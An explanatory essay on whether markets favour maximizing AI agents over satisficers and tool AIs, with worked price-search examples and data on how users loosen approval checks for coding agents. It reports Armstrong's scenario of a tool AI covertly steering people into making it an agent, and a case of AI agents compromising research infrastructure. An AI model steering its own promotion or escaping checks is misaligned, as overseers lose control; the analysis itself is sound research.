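# Economic selection for maximizers over satisficers in AI systems

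## Maximizers, satisficers, tools and agents

AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and a stand-in pursued hard enough tends to diverge from the real aim. Some researchers therefore propose making AI safer by building systems that stop once they find a good enough result. The hypothesis of economic selection for maximizers over satisficers is an objection to this proposal. It holds that such systems will lose out to competitors, because buyers and markets reward systems that act on their own and push for the most they can get.

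A *maximizer* is a decision maker that picks the option it expects to score highest on its objective. How much harm this can do depends on the objective, which in practice is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. The *principal* is the person or firm on whose behalf an AI system, a manager or an employee acts. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real aim when it is heavily optimized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of school test scores, which measure ability well until people teach to the test. In general, optimizing a proxy at first improves results on the real aim, but past some point it makes them worse while the proxy keeps rising.

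A proxy can be written as the true goal plus an error. Picking the options with the highest proxy scores therefore favours both options that are really good and options where the error happens to be large. If extreme goodness is more common than extreme error, optimizing harder keeps improving the outcome. If extreme error is more common, the top scorers are mostly options that the proxy badly misjudges, and their true value can fall without limit. Mathematicians have proved this for particular families of probability distributions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the second case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since human preferences have many dimensions that no proxy captures. It calls for a principled limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance where more optimization starts to do harm. The step from particular families to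 a general default is weak because, by the paper's own account, nobody can observe how the error is distributed. That uncertainty is a reason for caution but gives little basis for predicting that the second case will occur.

*Mild optimization* is the general name for designs that deliberately limit how strongly a system optimizes its objective. The standard example, from the *Mild optimization* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, is a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than spending more resources to raise its score in the twentieth decimal place. *Optimization strength* here means both how far a system searches and how extreme an option it will take to raise its score. A design can limit the search without limiting how extreme an option the system will take, and this is the main weakness of satisficing as a safety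 measure.

### Satisficing and its neighbours

The idea of the satisficer comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. The "economic man" of standard theory knows the available options, can work out their consequences and chooses the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex, and he described a simpler procedure. The decision maker examines options one after another and takes the first that reaches an *aspiration level*, the score at which an option counts as good enough.

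Simon's running example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller can't compare them all and pick the best. The same procedure can save a lot of work in chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves from the middle of a game has about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best line, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions he tried.

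The aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. This keeps the search from running forever in a poor environment and from stopping at the first mediocre option in a rich one. The 1955 paper does not contain the word "satisficing", which Simon introduced in a paper the following year. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he described search and satisficing as the two central concepts of his theory. A *satisficer* is a decision maker that searches until it finds an option meeting its aspiration level and stops there.

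Capping the objective, which people sometimes try, does not have the same effect, because a maximizer still searches for a higher expected score. Suppose a system's score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars don't raise the score, but the system can never be certain that one is pink, so a maximizer still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. Arbital points out that it may go to absurd lengths for the difference.

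A real satisficer would accept any plan with an expected score of at least, say, 0.95. This rule permits mild behaviour but doesn't require it, because a plan that reaches 0.99999999 by extreme means is also acceptable. The system takes the first acceptable plan it finds, which may be to build a maximizer and let it do the job.

The *quantilizer* is an attempt to close this gap. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person would be to perform them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards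 zero it approaches a maximizer.

Choosing at random from the top tenth makes any single action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If actions do harm that the score misses, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, or a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. An action that people almost never take, such as handing control to a maximizer, stays improbable however well it scores. This guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factors multiply across choices, so over ten separate choices the limit can rise from ten times to ten billion times. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

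### Searching for a price

A satisficer also resembles a maximizer that takes the effort of searching into account, but the two are different, as a small example shows.

A buyer needs a part, and price quotes are spread evenly between 80 and 120. A maximizer collects 20 quotes and takes the lowest. The lowest of *n* quotes averages 80 + 40/(*n* + 1), so it pays about 81.9 on average. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 90 takes the first quote at or below 90. A quarter of all quotes qualify, so on average it needs four quotes and pays 85, the midpoint between 80 and 90.

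The maximizer gets a lower price than the satisficer, but each quote takes time or money to obtain. If a quote costs 0.50, the maximizer's total cost is 91.9 and the satisficer's is 87. If a quote costs 0.05, the maximizer's total is lower, at 82.9 compared with 85.2. The totals are equal when a quote costs about 0.19.

Neither buyer is doing the best possible. Suppose a buyer holds a quote of *r* and considers asking for one more, at cost *c*. The new quote is lower with probability (*r* − 80)/40, and when it is lower it saves (*r* − 80)/2 on average. The expected saving is the product, (*r* − 80)²/80. Asking again pays as long as this exceeds *c*, so the buyer should stop at the first quote at or below

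80 + √(80*c*).

At 0.50 a quote the threshold is about 86.3, and at 0.05 it is 82.

| Buying rule | Average price | Average number of quotes | Total at 0.50 a quote | Total at 0.05 a quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 20 | 81.9 | 20 | 91.9 | 82.9 |
| First at or below 90 | 85.0 | 4 | 87.0 | 85.2 |
| First at or below 86.3 | 83.2 | 6.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| First at or below 82 | 81.0 | 20 | 91.0 | 82.0 |

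So the best policy is itself a stopping rule, and it looks exactly like satisficing. The two differ in how the threshold is set. The optimizer calculates it from the cost of a quote and the distribution of prices, while the satisficer uses an aspiration level based on experience. In an appendix, Simon also worked out the optimal rule for the house seller, and observed that using it would require knowing nearly the full distribution of offers in every later period. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high threshold, watches the offers and adjusts it.

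Simon's 1978 lecture contrasts this with the work of the economist George Stigler, who in 1961 treated search as ordinary maximization, with the cost of search set equal to its marginal return. Simon had shown the same formal equivalence between search and maximization in 1956. He allowed that satisficing with adapting aspirations might match the optimum in the long run, but thought it mattered more that people could carry it out. *Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), distinguishes cases by what the decision maker knows. Satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, but it can do better when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. The price example is of the first kind, so it is a fairly hard test for the satisficer.

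The objection that satisficers lose therefore applies only to systems that stop at the wrong point, since a system that stops early but at the right point loses nothing. The size of the loss depends on the price of a quote. An aspiration level of 90 costs the buyer 0.7 more than the best rule when quotes cost 0.50, and 3.2 more when they cost 0.05. It would be exactly right at 1.25 a quote. The objection gains force as search gets cheaper, because the best threshold falls towards 80 and the gap between the best rule and an aspiration level that doesn't fall with it grows.

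In this example, a satisficer behaves much like a quantilizer until prices change. The first quote at or below 90 is a random draw from the cheapest quarter, so a 0.25-quantilizer working from the same quotes would pay the same prices. If all prices rise by 20, the satisficer finds no acceptable quote until its aspiration level adjusts, whereas the quantilizer keeps buying from the cheapest quarter, now between 100 and 110. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* makes the same distinction for models that imitate past behaviour together with its rewards. Asking such a model for a fixed reward gives something like a satisficer, while asking for a reward at some percentile of those already seen gives a quantilizer.

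So far the buyer has cared only about price. Suppose now that every quote below 81 comes from a seller whose parts fail, which costs the buyer 20 and can't be seen in the price. The expected failure cost of a random quote is 0.50. For the satisficer with a threshold of 90 it is 2, four times as much, which is the most that the quantilizer's guarantee allows. For the maximizer, who takes the lowest of 20 quotes, it is about 7.9, because the lowest quote falls below 81 roughly 40% of the time. Even if each quote costs only 0.05 to obtain, the maximizer's true total is 90.9, compared with 87.2 for the satisficer. Advocates of mild optimization have this case in mind, and it depends entirely on the bad options being concentrated among those that look best.

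### Tools and AI agents

Another safety proposal restricts what a system does with its answer. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set it out in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. He described two programs, a tool and an agent, that both start by calculating from the available data which action would maximize some parameter. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options.

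Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. A *tool AI* computes and displays answers or plans and leaves the action to a person, while an *AI agent* carries out actions itself. Karnofsky held that computing a plan and acting on it are separable in most or all modern software, so programmers can usually choose which kind to build.

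He also insisted that a tool as a whole maximizes nothing, since it has no instruction to increase the parameter in the world. That is a fair point about the complete program, but its first step is still a search for the highest score. A tool AI's safety comes from having a person between the calculation and the action, while a satisficer's comes from a more limited search. A designer can include either safeguard without the other, as four versions of the purchasing program show.

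| | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool AI** | Collects 20 quotes and shows the buyer the cheapest | Shows the buyer the first quote at or below 90 |
| **AI agent** | Collects 20 quotes and orders from the cheapest seller | Orders from the first seller at or below 90 |

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known argument that competition favours less restrained AI systems. It holds that users want systems that act and that competition penalises those that do not. If so, buyers will move from the top row of this table (tools) to the bottom (agents). The argument does not show that they will also move between the columns, from satisficers to maximizers. A firm tired of approving every order can automate the ordering and keep the aspiration level of 90.

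The bottom right-hand cell also holds more than toy programs. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project on AI agents with no objective function to maximize. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the research group AI Impacts argues that a system can tend to bring about some outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Utility maximization, by definition, requires consistently pursuing one evaluation of everything, but a machine can push towards a goal without doing that.

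The rows and columns interact, however. An AI agent that can write and run programs could build a maximizer, which Arbital identifies as a likely satisficing solution. A tool AI with the same aspiration level could at most recommend building one, and a person could refuse. It is therefore harder for an AI agent to remain a satisficer than for a tool AI. An argument for AI agents supports maximizers only if buyers also pay for stronger search or satisficing AI agents do not stay satisficers.

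Karnofsky had already considered an early form of the competitive objection, which held that teams racing for power would choose to build AI agents. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and should be stopped through security measures. This reply assumes the builder knows the step is reckless, so it applies less well to a firm that automates a routine task because the approvals take too long.

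### Three channels of selection

Selection can reach AI systems by three routes, which reward different things.

The first channel is choice by principals. A firm compares the available systems and picks the one it likes best. It may care about the quality of the result, the running cost, the speed and the chance of an expensive accident, so in principle this channel can favour restraint as easily as ambition. With quotes at 0.50, a buyer who looks at total outlay prefers the satisficer. But cost can also count against a mild design. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to sample many outputs from a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, and keep one of the best. Getting output at the level of the best in a hundred then takes about a hundred samples. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, this is likely to be uncompetitive with training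 a bigger model for longer.

Developers supply a second channel of selection when they train models and choose which to release. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters to raise a measured score, and developers then release the finished versions that perform best. As Maier and colleagues describe it, training makes parameter settings with high proxy scores more and more probable. This process therefore selects for the proxy score, whatever the buyer wants. A developer who graded purchasing programs on price paid would keep the one that takes the lowest of 20 quotes, even if each quote cost 0.50 and the cheapest parts failed, because the grade includes neither the cost of quotes nor the cost of failures.

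Training that maximizes a score can produce a system that is not a maximizer. The score records behaviour on the training tasks, and a satisficer with a demanding aspiration level can also score well. Maier and colleagues themselves argue against what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model satisfies the objective it was trained on. Limited model capacity, finite data and imperfect search for the best parameters each leave a gap between that objective and what the model learns. They see this gap as a further way for a system to end up pursuing something its developers did not intend.

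The third channel is *market selection*, the process by which some firms or products grow and others shrink or disappear because of their results. It can happen even if no one prefers maximizers or knows which firms use them. But it is weaker when there is less competition, because a firm may then have *slack*, meaning resources or profit beyond what it needs to survive, which allow it to do less than its best. When each quote costs 0.50, the firm that buys at the first price below 90 pays 0.7 more for each part than a rival with the best possible rule. It can do so indefinitely if it has 5 of slack on each part, but if it has only 0.50, it loses money on every part until it changes the rule or closes.

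## Why buyers turn tools into agents

A tool AI needs a person to act on its output, which adds delay and labor costs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that buyers will not keep paying for this. The economic reason is that AI agents get more done, and the technical reason is that a system able to choose its own actions also learns better. If both are true, firms that stick to tools will have slower, less intelligent systems.

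### The reviewer as bottleneck

According to the economic argument, buyers value advice for the result it helps them get, so a system that delivers the result directly is worth more to them, other things being equal. For example, a driver who asks for a route wants to reach the destination, and a trader who asks for a tip wants the profit.

The next step uses Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to estimate the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

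1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, this stays below 1/(1 − *f*).

Suppose a job takes 10 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human checking. A faster machine speeds up only the machine work, so it can't make the whole job more than twice as fast while the check remains. A machine 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 10.1, or to 0.1 if the buyer also drops the check.

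| Speed of the machine | Minutes with the check | Minutes without it | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20 | 10 | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 11 | 1 | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 10.1 | 0.1 | 101 times faster |

The better the machine, the more a human reviewer slows it down. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, improving the program can't more than double the overall speed, while a rival without an overseer doesn't have this limit. Gwern sees the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of this problem. In 2012 its faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour, and a firm that can't keep people in the loop without falling behind its rivals will struggle to find such a fault before the losses mount.

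But the table exaggerates the pressure on most buyers. In every row, dropping the check saves the same ten minutes of someone's time. A firm with six such jobs a day saves an hour a day, whether its machine is slow or fast. The 101-fold gain matters only to a firm that can use far more jobs than its reviewers can check, or that loses money with each moment of delay. Trading fits this description, and so does the American military drone programme, which according to Gwern grew so quickly that the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee the aircraft.

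### When a principal drops the check

A check also catches mistakes, so its speed cost can't settle the matter alone. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's result contains a serious mistake, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of one check, including the delay. Without the check, the principal expects to lose *pL* on each job. With it, the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Dropping the check therefore pays when

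*pdL* < *c*,

that is, when the mistakes the reviewer would have caught cost less on average than the checking.

If the reviewer earns $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10. If the check catches 80% of mistakes and each mistake would cost $500, it pays for itself as long as the AI errs in more than 2.5% of jobs. At an error rate of 5%, each $10 check saves $20 on average. If a better model brings the rate down to 2%, the check saves only $8, and a principal who calculates this will stop checking. For mistakes that cost $50,000, the same principal should go on checking until the error rate falls below one in 4,000. This calculation includes only the principal's own losses, so a firm will drop the check earlier than other people would want when most of the harm falls on them.

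Better AI lowers *p*, and it can also lower *d*, because reviewers who lose practice catch fewer mistakes. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow their satellite navigation without looking. Reviewers may also spoil correct results. If they do this with probability *e*, the check prevents *pd* failures per job and causes (1 − *p*)*e* new ones. With *p* and *e* both at 1% and *d* at 50%, it prevents 5 failures in every 1,000 jobs and causes about 10, so it isn't worth having even if it's free.

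Gwern thinks this happened in "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program did most of the playing, but the humans still added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including slips of the mouse. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. But the human check is unusually easy to drop in chess. Unlike a hospital or a bank, chess players can measure a program's error rate over thousands of games, lose only one game to a blunder, and can have the program pursue exactly what they want, which is to win, rather than a proxy for it.

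YouTube's recommender, another of Gwern's cases, has little to do with the step from tool to AI agent, and is better evidence that stronger optimization pays. It used to predict which video a user would watch next. YouTube replaced it with a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward, so that it could take the later effects of each recommendation into account. Its lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system optimized its score over a longer period, but it didn't remove a human reviewer, because nobody had been approving the old recommendations one by one.

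Gwern also doubts that a tool stays a tool once people trust it. Many drivers follow Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, without thinking, and their driving changes the traffic. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests variants of the product to increase its use. If so, the software, the company and the drivers together behave much like an AI agent whose reward is usage. In the inequality above, a reviewer who never says no has a *d* of zero, so the principal spends resources on a review that has no effect.

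Gwern expects buyers to prefer AI agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, but allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption. In these exceptions *L* is large or *p* is high, so the economic argument is a prediction about how *L* and *p* will change. It is most convincing for cheap, frequent tasks whose errors are easy to measure.

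*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, argues that narrow systems will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task, including developing new services. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gwern quotes, had argued the opposite in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that an economy contains too many kinds of task for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready. The reviewer's position is no safer under either view, because a narrow service can also place orders without approval. Such a service is still an AI agent, though one with less room to do harm.

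### Acting in order to learn

The technical argument would matter even to a buyer who doesn't need speed. If being able to act makes a system more intelligent, tools will give worse advice than agents, as well as being slower.

*Active learning*, in which a program chooses the data it learns from, is the clearest illustration. Suppose a program has to find the pressure at which a valve fails, between 0 and 1 on some scale. If it receives test results at random pressures, it needs on the order of 1,000 to locate the failure point to within 0.001, because it has to wait for results that happen to fall close to that point on either side. If it chooses the pressures, it can test at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024. In general, for a permitted error ε, choosing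 the tests reduces the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

Gwern presents this as a toy-problem result, and it depends on tests that are never wrong. For experiments that compare several treatments, he cites smaller gains of 50% or more over dividing the effort evenly among them.

The same kind of choice appears throughout modern AI. Attention mechanisms let a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and other methods let it spend more computation on hard cases. Programs can select their own training examples or search for better network designs. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from human games and then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips anything, so a record of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. A system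 that tries a movement, improves it and tries again can learn to grip objects.

This evidence is good, but much of it isn't about the products a buyer chooses between. Gwern counts a program as acting when it decides which part of an image to examine, but that program can still give its answer to a person and wait. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a computer, and the finished program could just as well have advised a human player. Developers can use nearly all of these methods to build a better tool AI. The exceptions are experiments in the outside world, and even there a person can carry out the tests that a program proposes. Relying on a person brings back the delay, so for these experiments the technical argument partly reduces to the economic one.

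Gwern also argues, in what he calls a trivial proof, that the best AI agent should do at least as well as the best tool AI, and better where acting helps. This is because an agent can choose only to communicate, and then it works as a tool AI. The argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and that it look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration where action is useful.

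The proof compares the best possible systems, but a buyer gets a real one, which may not have learned when to stop. Gwern concedes that the more flexible designs are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. Adding options cannot lower the highest available score, but if the score is a proxy, the extra options include more with misleading scores, like the cheap parts that failed in the earlier price example.

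Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that AI systems get most of their intelligence from predicting static data, not from acting as agents. He describes a model of the GPT-3.5 generation as a huge text predictor, which took 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter that makes it useful as a chatbot or an AI agent. Developers can adjust a model trillions of times by having it predict existing text, which they could not do if every adjustment had to wait for the model to act and receive a reward. The 99.9% is probably too high for current models, since developers now invest far more in reinforcement learning. Barak accepts that AI agents are useful and doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, so his view doesn't refute the bottleneck argument. It even supports the argument slightly, because if the adapter is light, turning a tool into an AI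 agent takes little extra computation.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further than Barak. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose *Scientist AI*, a highly capable system with no agency. It has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. Its training has a single correct solution for every question, so in the ideal case it has no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world.

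The proposal addresses the valve example. A system with accurate probabilities can calculate which experiment would be most informative, and people can run that experiment, so scientific discovery doesn't need an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning. The proposal is a research plan, though, and a system trained with finite computation would only approximate the correct probabilities.

Economic pressure remains the harder problem for the Scientist AI. Its designers acknowledge that a user could turn it into an AI agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, feeding the observations back and asking again. They also expect competition between companies and countries to select for more autonomous systems, and think only global coordination can prevent this. The design fits the market better as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action does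 harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This keeps a check in place without the ten-minute delay. It also makes AI agents safer to buy, and so would probably speed up their adoption.

### A tool that recommends its own promotion

A tool AI might itself suggest being turned into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a tool AI that has to find the best plan for achieving some goal with its controller's resources, such as money, energy and influence. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan works better the smarter the tool is. The plan could also do this without saying so openly, either as a side effect of a complicated scheme or by having people consult the tool often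 and always follow its advice.

Readers of the post objected that this depends on what the tool searches. Google Maps doesn't answer a question about Tunbridge Wells with a route to Timbuktu, and a program that only compares roads can't suggest changing itself. One suggestion was to give the tool a finite task and tell it to stop afterwards. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He accepted that the example was a toy and that the real question was how far it generalises.

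General-purpose models can write about anything, including their own set-up, so the restriction to roads doesn't protect their users. But the argument also depends on the tool seeking the "best" plan. A tool that satisfices would stop at the first adequate plan, and for most everyday goals an ordinary plan is adequate and much easier to find. The danger Armstrong describes is therefore greatest for a tool that is already a maximizer. One commenter raised a more mundane concern, asking how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

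### How much autonomy users grant

Records of how people use coding agents show something like this gradual process. Claude Code, from the AI developer Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and for a long time it asked for approval before each action by default. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reported that the longest stretches of work without stopping, roughly the top one in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more freedom than users were giving them.

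Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving each step and instead watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong, which takes less effort. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users eventually changing a default they never liked, according to the Anthropic study. People who dislike working this way may also never reach 750 sessions.

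In August 2026 Anthropic dropped user approvals as the default for many Claude Code customers. Instead, a classifier, a second AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each action (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By then 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Users who still received prompts approved 97% of them.

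To test how well these approvals worked, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

These figures supply the missing *d* in the inequality. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds of a $60-an-hour programmer's time, it costs about 17 cents. At a detection rate of 13.6%, reading is worth the cost only if the expected loss per command exceeds $1.23. At 5%, the threshold rises to $3.33. Routine commands rarely carry that much risk. The human adds even less with the classifier in place. The testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

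Anthropic sells the product. Its testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, also write that users of the rival coding tool Cursor stop reading carefully after enough prompts. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

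Among business customers, users of auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (finished sets of changes that a programmer submits for merging), a much smaller gain than the 101-fold speed-up in the Amdahl example. If removing the prompts explains the whole difference, Amdahl's law implies that the prompts had taken up about a fifth of the time. But heavy users may have been the first to adopt auto mode, in which case its true effect is smaller.

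People also kept checking where their judgement mattered more. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. At several firms that use auto mode, engineers are still given the finished work to review. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is roughly what the inequality predicts, since a plan needs only one check and a mistake in it can waste hours of work.

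OpenAI's researchers have delegated more work to AI agents than most. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, reports that until June the company's AI agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. But over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

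OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that AI agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had changed what they delegated over that period, so better choices may explain part of the improvement. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex coding of the software that runs finished models.

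So OpenAI's researchers hand over work that the AI agent is more likely than not to get wrong. Gwern's argument relies mainly on AI agents becoming better than their reviewers, but here it seems to be enough that failures do little harm. A researcher who can see that an attempt has failed loses some computing time and tries again. The company has been more cautious where failures are harder to contain. In July it temporarily shut down a service used for training after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and restored it under tighter restrictions. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

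Even a medical clinic could reduce human checks in stages. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions only afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

The schedule is a sensible way to estimate *p*. If a perfectly attentive physician finds no serious mistake in 100 cases, the true error rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 clean cases, it is below about 0.6%. These limits may be good enough for acne creams, but a 0.6% rate of serious mistakes would be far too high for chemotherapy. The clinic could also limit the possible loss by letting the system choose only from a short list of mild treatments.

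In both programming and AI research, people gave AI agents more freedom to act, as Gwern predicted, though more slowly and with more supervision than his argument alone would suggest. None of the figures measures how strongly the systems optimize. A 45-minute session may be a search for the best possible program or a series of small, good-enough repairs. Auto mode even limits extreme options while giving the agent more autonomy, because its classifier blocks destructive or irreversible actions that might have helped with the task. The figures therefore don't show whether buyers will also pay for stronger optimization, and among Gwern's cases only YouTube's recommender offers direct evidence that they might.

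## Why competition might reward agents that maximize

A buyer who lets an AI agent place orders still decides how hard it should look for a bargain. Competition disadvantages mild optimization only if AI agents that optimize harder tend to win. One reason to expect this is that many rewards go only to whoever comes first.

### Winner takes the contract

Suppose the two buyers from the price-quote example work for rival firms, and the firm that finds the cheaper part wins a contract. A quote's quality runs from 0 for a price of 120 to 1 for a price of 80. The satisficer takes the first quote at or below 90, so the quality of its quote falls between 0.75 and 1 and averages 0.875. The maximizer takes the best of 20 quotes, and the quality of that quote averages 0.952, about 9% higher.

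With this small advantage, the maximizer wins about 81% of the contracts. A satisficer with quality *s* wins only if all 20 of the maximizer's quotes are worse, which happens with probability *s*²⁰. Averaged over all values between 0.75 and 1, the satisficer's chance of winning is

4 × (1 − 0.75²¹) / 21 ≈ 0.19.

The maximizer would earn 9% more than the satisficer if customers paid each firm in proportion to quality, but it earns more than four times as much when the firm with the better result wins the whole contract. The satisficer does even worse against more rivals, winning about 2% of the contracts against ten such maximizers, when an equal share would be 9%.

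At 0.50 a quote, collecting 20 quotes instead of an average of four also costs a firm 8 more. Switching to the maximizer raises its chance of winning by 31 percentage points, from 50% to 81% if the rival satisfices and from 19% to 50% if the rival maximizes. Switching therefore pays whenever the contract is worth more than about 26, whatever the rival does. If both firms switch, each still wins half the contracts but is 8 worse off.

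If each quote costs 0.05, a contract worth 2.6 is enough to start this race. In *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic study of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect search costs to fall in this way. They argue that AI agents can evaluate thousands of options at once and search exhaustively where people have to sample.

But the satisficer loses this contest because its aspiration level is low. A more demanding one does much better against the same rival.

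| Satisficer accepts the first quote at or below | Average number of quotes | Average quality | Contracts won against the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 0.875 | 19% |
| 86.3 | 6.3 | 0.921 | 29% |
| 83.1 | 12.8 | 0.961 | 50% |
| 82 | 20 | 0.975 | 63% |

With a threshold of 82, the satisficer collects as many quotes on average as the maximizer and wins 63% of the time. It stops early when it gets a very good quote and keeps going when good quotes are slow to arrive, whereas the maximizer always collects 20. A maximizer that could choose when to stop would adopt the same rule.

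The threshold a satisficer needs to win, however, depends on how hard its rival searches. If the rival starts collecting 100 quotes, the satisficer with a threshold of 82 wins only 20% of the contracts. It can raise its aspiration level after each loss, as Simon's satisficers do, but then the rival can search harder still. The satisficer may keep its procedure but lose the restraint that made it attractive for safety, because it ends up accepting only options nearly as extreme as the maximizer's.

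Not every competition depends on the quality of the result. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it does the task as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can create it as early. The contract contest rewards only performance. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 does badly in that contest, but it is more cost-competitive because it needs only a fifth of the quotes.

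Kokotajlo applied the distinction to impact regularization, a relative of mild optimization that makes a system avoid large effects on the world, and called his judgements "hot takes". He guessed that such systems would be cost-competitive and fairly date-competitive. He expected them to perform badly as advisers to world leaders in a struggle for power, but well enough in an economy that AI takes over gradually.

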